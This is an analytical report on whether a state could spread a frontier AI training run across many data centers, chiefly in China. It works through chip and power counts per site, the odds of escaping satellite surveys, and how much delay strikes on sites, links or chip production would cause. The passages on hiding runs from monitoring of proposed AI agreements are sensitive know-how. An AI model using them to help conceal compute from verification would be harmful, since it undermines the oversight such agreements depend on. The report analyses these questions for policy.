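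The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), a government research institute, also treats large clusters as the normal place to train large models. In *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, it advises that training a large model from scratch requires a high-end center with at least 10,000 accelerators. It recommends smaller centers for adapting models, training small ones and answering users' requests.

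Zhou and colleagues want to pool chips across China, but they expect the largest developers to make little use of such a system. They write that these developers would rather have all their chips in one building. If that is impossible, the developers look for sites in the same city with the same kind of chip, and they use at most three because each site makes the system more complicated. A Chinese frontier run that outgrew its cluster would therefore most likely spread to one or two nearby sites, unless the government had a reason to insist on more.

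## How many sites would a frontier run need, and could they go unnoticed?

If a government did insist on more sites, each could be fairly small. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, would need about 78,000 chips like those in most of the Di-PS clusters. If the run were spread over ten sites, each would draw about 6 megawatts, far less than the data centers that public satellite surveys focus on. A run ten times as large could also use modest sites, but it would take a large part of China's supply of AI chips, which would be much easier to notice.

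### Chips and megawatts

The number of chips follows from the size of the run, the speed of each chip, the utilization and the time available:

chips = total FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × time)

Most of the Di-PS chips had a peak speed of 370 trillion operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, one chip completes about 1.28 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 78,000 chips to finish in that time.

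Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, China, has 170 megawatts of power for computers that together match 81,000 H100s, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The 78,000 chips in the example would match about 29,000 H100s, so at that rate they would draw roughly 60 megawatts.

| Size of the run (FLOP) | Chips in total | Chips at each of 10 sites | Chips at each of 50 sites | Power in total | Power at each of 10 sites | Power at each of 50 sites |
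|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 78,000 | 7,800 | 1,560 | 60 MW | 6 MW | 1.2 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 391,000 | 39,100 | 7,820 | 300 MW | 30 MW | 6 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 782,000 | 78,200 | 15,640 | 600 MW | 60 MW | 12 MW |

Cooling and other equipment add another 20 to 50 percent, according to Epoch AI. The table also leaves out any loss from splitting the run.

Utilization of 40 percent is optimistic. The Di-PS run reached about 15 percent. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 209,000 chips. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) reports 21.5 percent for a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters on recent Nvidia hardware. At 21.5 percent, the run would need about 145,000 of the slower chips.

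Better chips would reduce the number again. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76 of an H100 and Nvidia's B200 at about 2.5 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, 38,000 Ascend 910Cs or 12,000 B200s would be enough for 10²⁶ FLOP. The B200s would use roughly half as much power.

A developer could instead train for longer, since doubling the time halves the number of chips needed. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in the size of training runs since 2018 to longer training times. But if the developer fears an attack, a longer run also gives its rival more time to notice and act.

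### How large frontier runs are now

Grok 4's training run was still the largest known in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs would now use close to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Anthropic's figures are much lower. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that public estimates have typically been too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says that some of these models advanced the frontier and that some took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's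 Shortform* that McCandlish has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI had projected that about 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. If outsiders overestimated the compute used to train Claude, they may have overestimated it for other companies' models too. But McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a rival might need considerably more compute to match a Claude model.

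"Most" also allows exceptions, and these could be the models that matter most to a rival state. In a reply to backslashN, the outside commentator Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the company's next large pretraining run may take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. His guesses suggest that 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP is a reasonable range for a frontier run today, though the largest may soon exceed it.

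Newer models do not always need larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but that its development, including experiments, probably used more. It puts OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. A frontier project therefore needs many more chips than its final run does, along with the power to run them. Most experiments are much smaller than the final run and can each fit at a single site, so they are easy to spread across sites.

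At 40 percent utilization, the Horinger data center alone could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a year. A Chinese developer with access to a site like that would have little technical reason to split the smaller run. It would do so for protection, or because other customers were using the chips.

### The smallest useful site

In low-communication training, every island needs enough memory for the whole model's parameters, gradients and optimizer records. At 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes, and the working data can need as much again. Wojdyla's team used Nvidia racks that each had 64 working GPUs and about 12.8 terabytes of memory. With the simplest way of dividing the model, the largest that fitted in one rack had 360 billion parameters and took up only 5.8 terabytes. The GPUs needed much of the remaining memory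 for intermediate results and temporary copies of parameters held on other GPUs.

Wojdyla explains that the team fit 535 billion parameters by keeping each of the model's experts on fixed GPUs and sending the data to that expert. The model's records would fill about two-thirds of a rack. Going by these two cases, a trillion-parameter model would need two or three racks, which together draw about half a megawatt.

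In 100 days at 40 percent utilization, an island of three racks could complete only about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 60 islands of that size, and a run of 10²⁷ about 600. Published tests on models with a billion parameters or more have used at most 16 islands. With 16 islands, each would need about 4,900 of the slower chips and 4 megawatts for the 10²⁶ run, or 49,000 chips and nearly 40 megawatts for the 10²⁷ run. The evidence so far therefore supports dividing a frontier run among sites with thousands or tens of thousands of chips, but not among sites with a few hundred.

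Using more islands also raises the total number of chips, because each token teaches the model less. From the experiments by Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that going from one island to eight is like losing a third of the compute. To reach the same quality, a developer would need about 1.5 times as much. Extending the trend, Epoch AI gets a factor of 6 for 10,000 islands. The same curve gives about 1.6 for ten islands and 2.1 for fifty:

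extra compute factor = 1.5^(log₈ of the number of islands)

The true penalty could be smaller, because the experiments used small models and the loss of quality shrank as the models grew. But nobody has tested fifty islands on a large model, so the penalty could also be larger.

A project with fifty sites could, however, link neighboring sites with fast fiber and run them as ten islands of five sites each, which would lower the factor from 2.1 to 1.6.

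Fast links are also more practical for models of today's size than for the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, which required sites of about 80 megawatts or more. The gradients of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes at 2 bytes each, so a link of 16 terabits per second could send them in one second, or 5 percent of a 20-second step. In Epoch AI's design, one pair of fibers carries about 51 terabits per second and one rack can send 28.8. Synchronous training could therefore include sites with only a few racks, without any loss of quality, if dedicated fiber reached every site.

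### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

All these limits apply to pretraining. In reinforcement learning, most of the work needs much less contact between sites. A typical cycle works as follows:

1. Copies of the model generate many answers to each problem.
2. A program scores every answer against the others for the same problem.
3. The training chips adjust the parameters to make the better answers more likely, then send the new version out to the copies.

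The chips that generate answers only receive new parameters and send back text, and do not have to combine results with one another. They do not store gradients or the optimizer's records, so they need about 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16, plus working memory. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they keep generating with a version of the model that is typically two to five updates old, which gives the next version time to arrive.

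Sending a new 2-terabyte version of a trillion-parameter model takes about 27 minutes at 10 Gbps, or under 3 minutes at 100 Gbps. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each, at 4 bytes per token, total only 40 gigabytes and take about half a minute to send back at 10 Gbps.

Generating answers also takes up most of the chips' time. The calculations are simple, but having to keep reading the model's parameters from memory slows the chips down. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, more than 800 nodes in a distributed network generated answers to train a 32-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI reports that these nodes used four times as much compute as the nodes that updated the model. The ratio was higher because the software discarded groups of answers whose scores were of no use for training.

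In December 2025, INTELLECT-2 was still the largest decentralized reinforcement-learning run Epoch AI knew of. Prime Intellect has also generated artificial training data over a scattered network, in a project called SYNTHETIC-2, but it trained its larger INTELLECT-3 model in one place. The decentralized method has worked with hundreds of machines, though on a model far smaller than those at the frontier.

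Suppose reinforcement learning made up half of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and generating answers took four-fifths of that half, as in INTELLECT-2. About 31,000 of the 78,000 chips could then work at sites that never exchange training updates. The other 47,000 would still have to train the model together, but if they were split across ten sites, each site would need only 4,700. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, less of a run needs large or well-connected sites.

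### The price of spreading

The loss of speed can be small, about 5 or 6 percent in both the Di-PS run and Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design. With many islands, making up for the loss of quality could cost much more. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of an AI data center at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, including the chips. At that rate, a 60-megawatt project would cost $2.3 billion. If fifty islands needed 2.1 times as many chips, that would add about $2.6 billion. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the extra cost would be about $26 billion. A developer that could not get the extra chips would have to train for 210 days instead of 100.

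A project can avoid this by paying for fast fiber. Even for a run 50 times larger than 10²⁷ FLOP, the network in Epoch AI's design would cost no more than several billion dollars. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. Those deals cover the company's whole network, so they are a poor guide to the cost of one run.

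The costs of staff and permits are harder to estimate. Every site needs skilled workers, materials and local approval, and a fiber route that crosses several jurisdictions needs permission from each. Epoch AI adds that saving checkpoints and scheduling work become more complicated. A government could speed up the permits, but it would still need engineers who can keep a run going across dozens of sites. One unreliable site can take up a lot of their time, as cluster E probably did in the Di-PS run.

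Spreading chips across many sites also limits which training methods a developer can use later. Scattered sites cannot run methods that need constant fast communication, but a single large cluster can run both those methods and any designed for scattered sites. If a new technique needed such communication, a developer with scattered chips would fall behind.

American companies do gain something from using smaller sites, which are easier to connect to the grid. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centers that agreed to reduce their use for about 22 hours a year. China has less to gain because it has already built high-voltage lines, which make it easier to supply very large sites. Some lines of this type carry over 10 gigawatts. If China chose to use many small sites, a shortage of electricity would be a less likely reason, although a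 shortage of chips in any one place could explain the choice.

### What a satellite survey finds

The best public survey of AI data centers, by Epoch AI, probably covers only about half of the world's AI compute, though the share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. Epoch's researchers usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news story or another database, then examine satellite images, permits and company documents. They look for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

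The 99 sites in the survey range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000. Epoch AI gives priority to the biggest, though it includes smaller ones outside the United States, and acknowledges that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. A frontier run would need sites of about these sizes, including the extra chips that more islands require:

| Size of the run (FLOP) | One site | Each of 10 sites | Each of 50 sites |
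|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 60 MW | 9 MW | 3 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 300 MW | 47 MW | 13 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 600 MW | 94 MW | 26 MW |
| 10²⁸ | 6,000 MW | 940 MW | 260 MW |

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP could escape a survey like this even if it used only one site. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP at one site would make that site among the largest in the world, but if the run were split across ten sites, each would be just below 100 megawatts. At 10²⁸ FLOP, each site would be large enough to attract attention even if there were fifty of them. If developers keep making their runs several times larger each year, the sites will soon be too large to go unnoticed. But if they get most of their progress from better methods, as McCandlish says they recently have, runs may stay small enough to spread among ordinary-looking facilities.

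China had 633 large and very large data centers in 2023, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). AI servers can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average servers, so a few megawatts of them would fill only a small part of a large building. Ordinary cloud data centers can also hold AI chips. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon building, which has no obvious cooling fans outside, can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this kind of building to become less practical for AI as chips use more power.

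Large sites are visible long before they start operating. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building started operating 20 months later, in June 2025. Epoch AI followed the construction in satellite images and used signs such as moving fans and water vapor above the cooling towers to judge whether buildings were running. A rival watching a site like that would have well over a year to decide what to do.

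The images show much less about what a building is used for. Cottier and Bye have studied Horinger closely, but their estimate of its capacity still ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI often does not know which company uses a data center, or how much of it. An observer might find all fifty sites and still not know that they were training one model. Most would look like commercial data centers, and some would also be doing commercial work.

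Public surveys are also a poor measure of what a government can find. Intelligence agencies have better images than researchers can buy, and they can intercept communications and recruit people inside a project. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) calls data centers costly to conceal, which is certainly true of the very large ones. For a site of 3 or 10 megawatts, a foreign agency would probably depend less on satellites than on other sources.

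### What spreading leaves in view

Splitting a run does not reduce the number of chips it needs, and may increase it. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 4 percent of them, or 9 percent if divided among fifty islands. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use 42 percent, or 91 percent if divided among fifty islands.

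Foreign analysts can estimate how many chips Huawei makes and where many of them go. Their estimates are too rough to show whether 4 percent are missing, but if nearly half were missing, China's cloud companies would run short and their customers would probably complain. This limit will loosen as Huawei produces more of its newer chips. For now, the chip supply makes a secret run of 10²⁷ FLOP much less plausible than it would seem from the size of the sites alone.

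The project would also leave traces through its power contracts, the network capacity it needed between sites, and deliveries of servers and cooling equipment. It would need more people too, because each of the fifty sites would need staff who could run the machines. Most of them would not have to know what model they were training, but the central team would. A spy or defector from that team could reveal the whole project, however small the sites were.

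The chance of keeping every site secret falls quickly as the number of sites grows. If each site had a 95 percent chance of staying unnoticed, independently of the others, ten sites would have a 60 percent chance of all staying unnoticed, and fifty sites only an 8 percent chance. In reality the chances would not be independent, because the sites would share suppliers, software and an operator, and discovering one could lead to several more.

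But a rival that wants to stop the run needs to find far more than one site. If each site again has a 95 percent chance of staying hidden, the rival would find on average two or three of the fifty, holding about 5 percent of the chips. It would know that the project existed and might know roughly how large it was, but it couldn't locate most of it.

backslashN sees Anthropic's figures as very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Another commenter there concludes that secret projects are easier than one such proposal assumed. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities take. If better methods triple what each operation achieves, Nesov estimates, a model like Claude Fable 5 would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP, and a stronger one would need more.

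Kryś and colleagues warn that distributed training makes runs harder both to detect and to shut down. At the sizes considered here, it mainly makes them harder to shut down, because an attacker would have to find more sites before it could stop the run. It adds little secrecy, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is already difficult to detect at one site.

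## What happens to a run when some of its sites or links are destroyed?

A low-communication run slows down when it loses sites, but it can continue as long as one complete copy of the model survives with enough chips to train it. The delay depends on the share of computing power lost, which can be large even if only a few sites are hit. Attacks are likely to do more damage than the random failures researchers have simulated. When Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, a storage service that had survived the loss of one group of buildings failed after the loss of a second.

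### Why the run can continue

Every island holds a full copy of the model, so if an attack destroys one, the others still have all the training progress up to the last exchange. In the Di-PS run, exchanges were about two hours apart, so losing a cluster would have wasted at most about two hours of that cluster's work.

Google's syncer leaves a missing island out of the average. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* says the syncer has a separate part for each island, and that part keeps working when the island is gone, so the operator does not have to restart anything. Plain DiLoCo tolerates losses less well because every island has to take part in each exchange. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) warns that training may become unstable if the software ignores failed exchanges, since the islands' models drift apart. It proposes exchanges that do not need to include every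 island, so a missed exchange only lets the models drift a little further.

A project would also need spare copies of its training data, because any share stored at only one site would disappear with it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, states that when a data center is lost, the run loses only the work that site had done since the last exchange. But a permanent loss also slows the rest of the run.

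### How much longer the run takes

Suppose a run should take T days. After a fraction f of the work is done, an attack permanently removes a share s of the computing power. The whole run then takes this many days:

T × [f + (1 − f) / (1 − s)]

If a 100-day run on ten equal sites loses three of them halfway through, the first half has taken 50 days. The second half would have taken another 50, but at 70 percent of the speed it takes 71, for a total of about 121 days. The table gives the total for other cases:

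| Computing power lost | Attack after 10% of the work | Attack after 50% | Attack after 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 days | 106 days | 101 days |
| 30% | 139 days | 121 days | 104 days |
| 50% | 190 days | 150 days | 110 days |
| 70% | 310 days | 217 days | 123 days |
| 90% | 910 days | 550 days | 190 days |

The delay to a run grows much faster than the share of its computing power that is destroyed. Destroying 70 percent causes more than five times as much delay as destroying 30 percent. An early attack also does far more harm than a late one, so a rival that waits until it is sure of the run's purpose will do much less harm.

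The formula can also be applied to runs that gain chips, and Google's tests of adding chips partway through a run support it. When a run has 25, 50 or 100 percent more chips for half of its work, the formula predicts it will take 90, 83 or 75 percent of the usual time. Google's runs took the predicted times, with little change in quality. But the model had only 2 billion parameters, and nobody has published a similar test in which a large run permanently loses sites.

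The formula may slightly overestimate the training time, because a model learns more from each token when fewer islands train it. By Epoch AI's estimate of that effect, the run that loses three of ten equal sites would take about 117 days instead of 121.

### Why evenness matters more than the number of sites

If the three largest of the ten sites hold 70 percent of the computing power and an attack destroys them halfway through, the run takes 217 days instead of 121, even though the project has again lost three of its ten sites.

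Adding small sites does little to protect a run if a few large sites still hold most of the computing power. If a project has fifty sites but two of them hold 60 percent of its computing power, losing those two halfway through a 100-day run would stretch it to 175 days. With ten equal sites, losing two at the same point would stretch it to about 113 days.

Magzimof, in *Our first data center security lesson in Israel*, suggests measuring concentration as regulators do for markets, by squaring each site's share of the total and adding the results. Ten equal sites score 0.10. If three of the ten hold 70 percent in equal shares and the other seven split the rest equally, the score is about 0.18, which is between the scores for five and six equal sites. Magzimof's company builds AI data centers in Israel and favors spreading them out.

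This index understates the danger from an attacker who can choose which sites to destroy. Three of six equal sites hold half of the computing power, while the three largest sites in the uneven project hold 70 percent. A better measure of protection is to estimate how many sites an attacker could realistically destroy, then calculate the share of computing power held by that number of the largest sites.

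### Synchronous and single-site runs

A synchronous run halts when it loses a site, until the software or the engineers remove the missing replicas, divide the data among the remaining ones and restart. Google's simulation assumes that this takes tens of seconds after an ordinary fault. It would probably take longer after the loss of a whole site, but even a full day would add only a day to the run. After that, the same formula applies if each surviving site holds a complete replica. So after a single attack that leaves the links intact, a well-prepared synchronous run might finish almost as soon as a low-communication one.

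The two kinds of run differ more in how much they depend on their links. Epoch AI's design connects 23 sites in a ring with a capacity of petabits per second. After one break the sites still form a chain, but a second break splits them into two groups that cannot exchange gradients. No ordinary connection could replace links of that capacity. Decoupled DiLoCo needs so little bandwidth that a project could reroute its traffic over commercial lines.

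A site that loses its connection still has its chips and can keep training alone, though it may have to discard that work when it reconnects. Even if it does, cutting off a share s of the computing power for D days delays the run by only s × D days. For example, cutting off three of ten equal sites for ten days delays the run by three days.

If a run uses a single site and that site is destroyed, training stops until the developer finds another cluster. Suppose a 100-day run is attacked at the halfway point, finding a new cluster takes 60 days, and the new cluster is half as fast. The run then takes 210 days in total if a checkpoint survives elsewhere, and 310 days if the developer has to start again. It is easy to keep a copy of the checkpoint at another location, because a trillion-parameter model and its training state take up 16 terabytes, which fit on one large hard drive and take 21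 minutes to send at 100 Gbps.

### Bringing in other clusters

Multi-site training would also help a project that had used only one site before the attack. The developer or its government could pool clusters that had never been part of the run and resume from the checkpoint. An attacker would therefore have to consider those clusters too.

The uneven project that loses 70 percent of its computing power halfway through finishes in 217 days without outside clusters. If it brings in outside clusters worth 40 percent of its original computing power, it returns to 70 percent of its original speed and finishes in 121 days. If connecting those clusters takes 30 days, it finishes in about 139 days.

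China seems well suited to replacing a destroyed site because its computing power is scattered. Huawei's Horinger site has about 5 percent of the national total, so about one in twenty of the chips at other sites could in principle replace it. If the replacement were spread over fifty islands, it would need about one chip in ten because learning would be less efficient.

This kind of pooling depends on low-communication methods. When Google added chips over links without reserved bandwidth, Decoupled DiLoCo became faster with every addition. Synchronous runs with 25, 50 or 100 percent more chips took 2 to 9 percent longer than with no extra chips, because they had to copy the model to the new chips and exchange gradients over longer distances.

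Switching training methods partway through a run appears to be possible, since the original DiLoCo experiment started from a small model that had already been partly trained in the ordinary way. Getting and combining the clusters is probably harder, because they may have different owners and different brands of chip, and their customers would have to give them up. A project that had prepared the software and rehearsed the switch might manage it in days or weeks, while one that had to adapt its training code to unfamiliar chips could need months.

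### Accidents and attacks

Most evidence that runs survive failures comes from real or simulated accidents that were mostly independent of one another and did only temporary damage.

An attacker who knows which sites are largest can choose to hit those. If three of ten sites instead fail at random, the project loses 30 percent of its computing power on average, however unevenly it has spread its chips, and the chance that the three largest fail together is 1 in 120.

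An attacker can also strike several sites at once. Magzimof cites a Google Cloud example in which two systems each work 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, so both are down only one millionth of the time. That calculation doesn't apply when a single decision can bring down both, because their failures are no longer independent.

Attacks can also continue while the project is recovering, so a layout that easily survives one strike may still fail in a long war. Suppose a 100-day run on ten equal sites loses one site every 20 days and replaces none of them. It still finishes, after about 147 days. If it loses one every 10 days, it never finishes, because it loses the last site on day 100 with 55 percent of the work done.

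In Google's simulation of a run on 1.2 million chips, accidental failures happened more often than any attacker could keep causing them. Software that handles constant small failures should have little trouble detecting the loss of a site and continuing without it. The tests don't show how much computing power would remain after an attack.

### What the sites share

Several buildings offer less protection than they seem to if they depend on the same things. Magzimof points out that four buildings supplied by one substation can all fail together, as can four campuses on the same fiber route. The main dependencies differ in how quickly a project could replace them:

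| Shared by the sites | Effect of losing it | How easily the project can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating server | Islands train alone and drift apart | Easily, if another site holds a recent copy |
| Long-distance fiber | One or more sites drop out | Easily for low-communication training, with difficulty for synchronous |
| Regional power | Every site in the region stops | Often within days, but damaged heavy equipment can take over a year |
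| Software | A fault or sabotage can affect every copy of the model | Quickly, once engineers find the fault and a sound checkpoint |
| Key staff | Repairs and reorganization slow down | Slowly |
| Chip supply | The project cannot make up its losses | Very slowly |

Clusters can keep training while their coordinating server is down, as those in Di-PS did. The server needs no accelerators, and a project that kept a standby copy in another region would lose little from an attack on the first.

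Regional power is harder to protect. In April 2025 the Spanish and Portuguese grid lost about 2,200 megawatts within seconds, and both countries blacked out in under half a minute. In 2024 a single fault disconnected about 1,500 megawatts of data centers in Virginia. Data centers have backup generators, but Magzimof says they typically hold only a day or two of fuel. A project is therefore safer with its sites on separate grids, which would be a reason against clustering them in a few hubs, as China is doing.

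Spreading a run across sites does not protect its software, and it may make staffing a greater weakness. Only a few engineers understand the whole system, and after an attack they would have to reorganize the run while local teams dealt with damaged sites. Chips are the hardest part to replace, because a project can move its model and data but cannot quickly make new chips.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

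The Iranian strikes of March 2026 are the best evidence of how a military attack affects a service spread over several sites. Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, groups of data centers that can take over from one another. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the zones are meant to protect against local failures such as a fire or a power cut.

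On March 1, objects struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. The authorities eventually cut the power to two groups of Amazon data centers there (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026). Amazon later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the Emirates and that another drone had landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and the effort to put out fires caused water damage.

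The Emirati region had three zones, and Amazon had designed its main storage service to withstand the complete loss of one. When the first zone lost power, the service carried on normally. Less than a day later a second zone lost power too, and customers' attempts to store or retrieve data began to fail at high rates. This account comes from Amazon's status updates, which IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) reproduces.

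The third zone was undamaged, but some services there had problems because they depended on the other two. For a time, customers could not start new virtual machines anywhere in the region, and the website they use to manage their systems also failed.

Amazon at first expected recovery to take several hours, then at least a day, and by the end of March 2 it was warning of a prolonged outage. Software changes let customers retrieve newly stored files by March 3, but full access to older files had to wait for Amazon to repair the damaged facilities. A later update quoted by Tom's Hardware put the recovery at several months.

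Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again later in March, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the loss of a second zone in April took the whole region offline.

On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that some of the damage was permanent and that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, according to an AFP report in Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). Data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the Emirati zones, was lost. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*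 (2026). Amazon was still working on the other two Emirati zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

Most customers had resumed work long before then. Amazon said they had moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

### What the strikes suggest about a training run

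A cloud service is in some ways harder to keep going than a training run. It has to respond to customers immediately, so an hour's outage is a failure, whereas a run can stop for an hour and finish an hour late. It also stores different data for every customer, while a run depends on one model that every island already holds. The storage service in the Emirates largely failed when it lost two of its three zones. After the same loss, a low-communication run on three equal islands would have continued at a third of its speed. A 100-day run hit halfway through would have taken 200 days in total.

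Even so, the experience in the Gulf should make developers cautious about plans that work in theory. Amazon had planned for the loss of one zone, but the attack damaged two. The undamaged zone turned out to depend on the damaged ones, and a training project might also discover such a dependency only when it lost a site. Repairs that would take hours or days after an accident took months, and further strikes undid some of the progress. Customers with copies in another region recovered fastest, which is a good reason to keep checkpoints far from the sites that produce them.

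A frontier run would be harder to move than most of those customers' systems. Amazon could offer them data centers in Europe, Asia and the United States, beyond the reach of the attacks. Ordinary cloud services can also run on widely available processors, but a frontier run needs tens of thousands of accelerators, and a country at war might have no spare ones outside its enemy's range.

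## How much delay would attacks cause, and would the threat still deter?

Attacks that destroy many of a determined state's accelerators would delay it but not stop it for good, because it could keep building new data centers. In a 2026 quantitative model, the delay is roughly one to five years for the United States or China, and at most three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence. Strategists disagree about whether such a delay would deter a government that expects superintelligence to decide its future. Spreading a project over more sites mainly increases the number of places an attacker has to hit, which makes a limited strike less plausible and an agreed limit on AI harder to monitor. It hardly changes the delay from losing a given share of the hardware.

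### How the strike model works

The slowdown formula for a single run assumes that nobody replaces the lost chips. The 2026 model instead covers a country's whole AI effort over several years, while it keeps building data centers and improving its methods. It has four steps:

1. The model's author picks a milestone, such as superintelligence, and sets the amount of "effective compute" needed to reach it. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips, so an algorithm that gets the same result from half the operations doubles it.
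2. A forecast of global computing power and Epoch AI's data on clusters give each country's hardware in future years. China starts with about 14 percent of the world total. The author assumes that this falls to 9 percent by the time of an attack, because the United States will have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and remote use of foreign chips.
3. A separate model of AI research estimates how fast algorithms improve, which depends partly on the computing power available for experiments.
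4. The author removes some of the hardware and runs the calculation again. The delay is the difference between the dates on which the country reaches the milestone with and without the attack.

The attacks range from a single round of strikes on data centers to a campaign without an end date:

| Attack | Effect on the date of the milestone |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50 to 90% of existing compute | Very little delay |
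| Stop advanced chip production | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but far less if the attack comes late |
| Do both | A similar peak, but late attacks keep more of their effect |
| Do both, then destroy 90% of new compute every month | The longest delay |

### Why new chips make up for lost ones

It may seem odd that a country could lose 90 percent of its computing power and hardly fall behind. The reason is that most of the chips it will own in a few years do not exist yet. Suppose a country's computing power triples every year, about as fast as China's grew in the year to June 2026. Call its computing power at the time of the attack 1. If the attack destroys a share s of it and reduces all later additions to a fraction q of what the country had planned, then after t years the country has:

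1 − s + q × (3ᵗ − 1)

The next table uses this formula to work out the delay to a milestone that depends only on the amount of hardware, leaving out better algorithms:

| Attack | Milestone due now | Milestone due in 1 year | Milestone due in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy 90% of existing compute | 7 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| Cut chip production by 90% | none | 21 months | 24 months |
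| Do both | 25 months | 25 months | 25 months |
| Do both, then destroy 90% of new compute | 49 months | 50 months | 50 months |

With the milestone two years away, the country was going to have nine times its present computing power by then, so destroying 90 percent of today's chips removes only a tenth of what it needs. But stopping chip production instead has no effect on a country that has already installed enough chips.

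This simple calculation reproduces the pattern in the 2026 model but not its exact delays. In that model, even the largest attack causes a delay of at most three years if it happens in the last year before superintelligence, probably because better algorithms partly make up for the missing hardware.

An attack on chip production causes the most delay if it happens years before the milestone, when there is little evidence that the rival's AI will be dangerous. By the time the evidence is strong, the rival has most of the chips it needs, so an attack would cause less delay.

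### Giving the surviving chips to one project

The model also includes a case where the government takes over 90% of the country's remaining computing power, gives it to the leading AI company, and does the same with every new data center. In the scenario that combines strikes on data centers and chip production, this cancels almost all of the delay.

The result makes sense because a leading company normally controls only part of its country's chips and uses many of those to serve customers. If it has 20 percent of the national total and uses 37 percent of that for customers, the author's starting figure, it has 12.6 percent of the national total left for research and training. If an attack then destroys 80 percent of the country's chips and the government gives the company nine-tenths of the rest, the company has 18 percent of the original total and can use all of it for research, so the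 project has more computing power than before the attack.

Multi-site training matters a great deal here because the surviving chips would be in many places. Epoch AI estimates that a run on fifty islands needs about 2.1 times as much compute to reach the same quality as a run on one. In a single large training run, the 18 percent would therefore do only as much as about 8.6 percent on one island, which is less than the company had before the attack. Experiments and most reinforcement learning would lose much less, since they don't need all the chips to train one model together.

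Otherwise, the layout of the sites does not affect the model's delays, because the author calculates them from the share of national computing power destroyed, however many strikes that takes. A country that loses half its chips at two sites is therefore delayed as long as one that loses half at two hundred.

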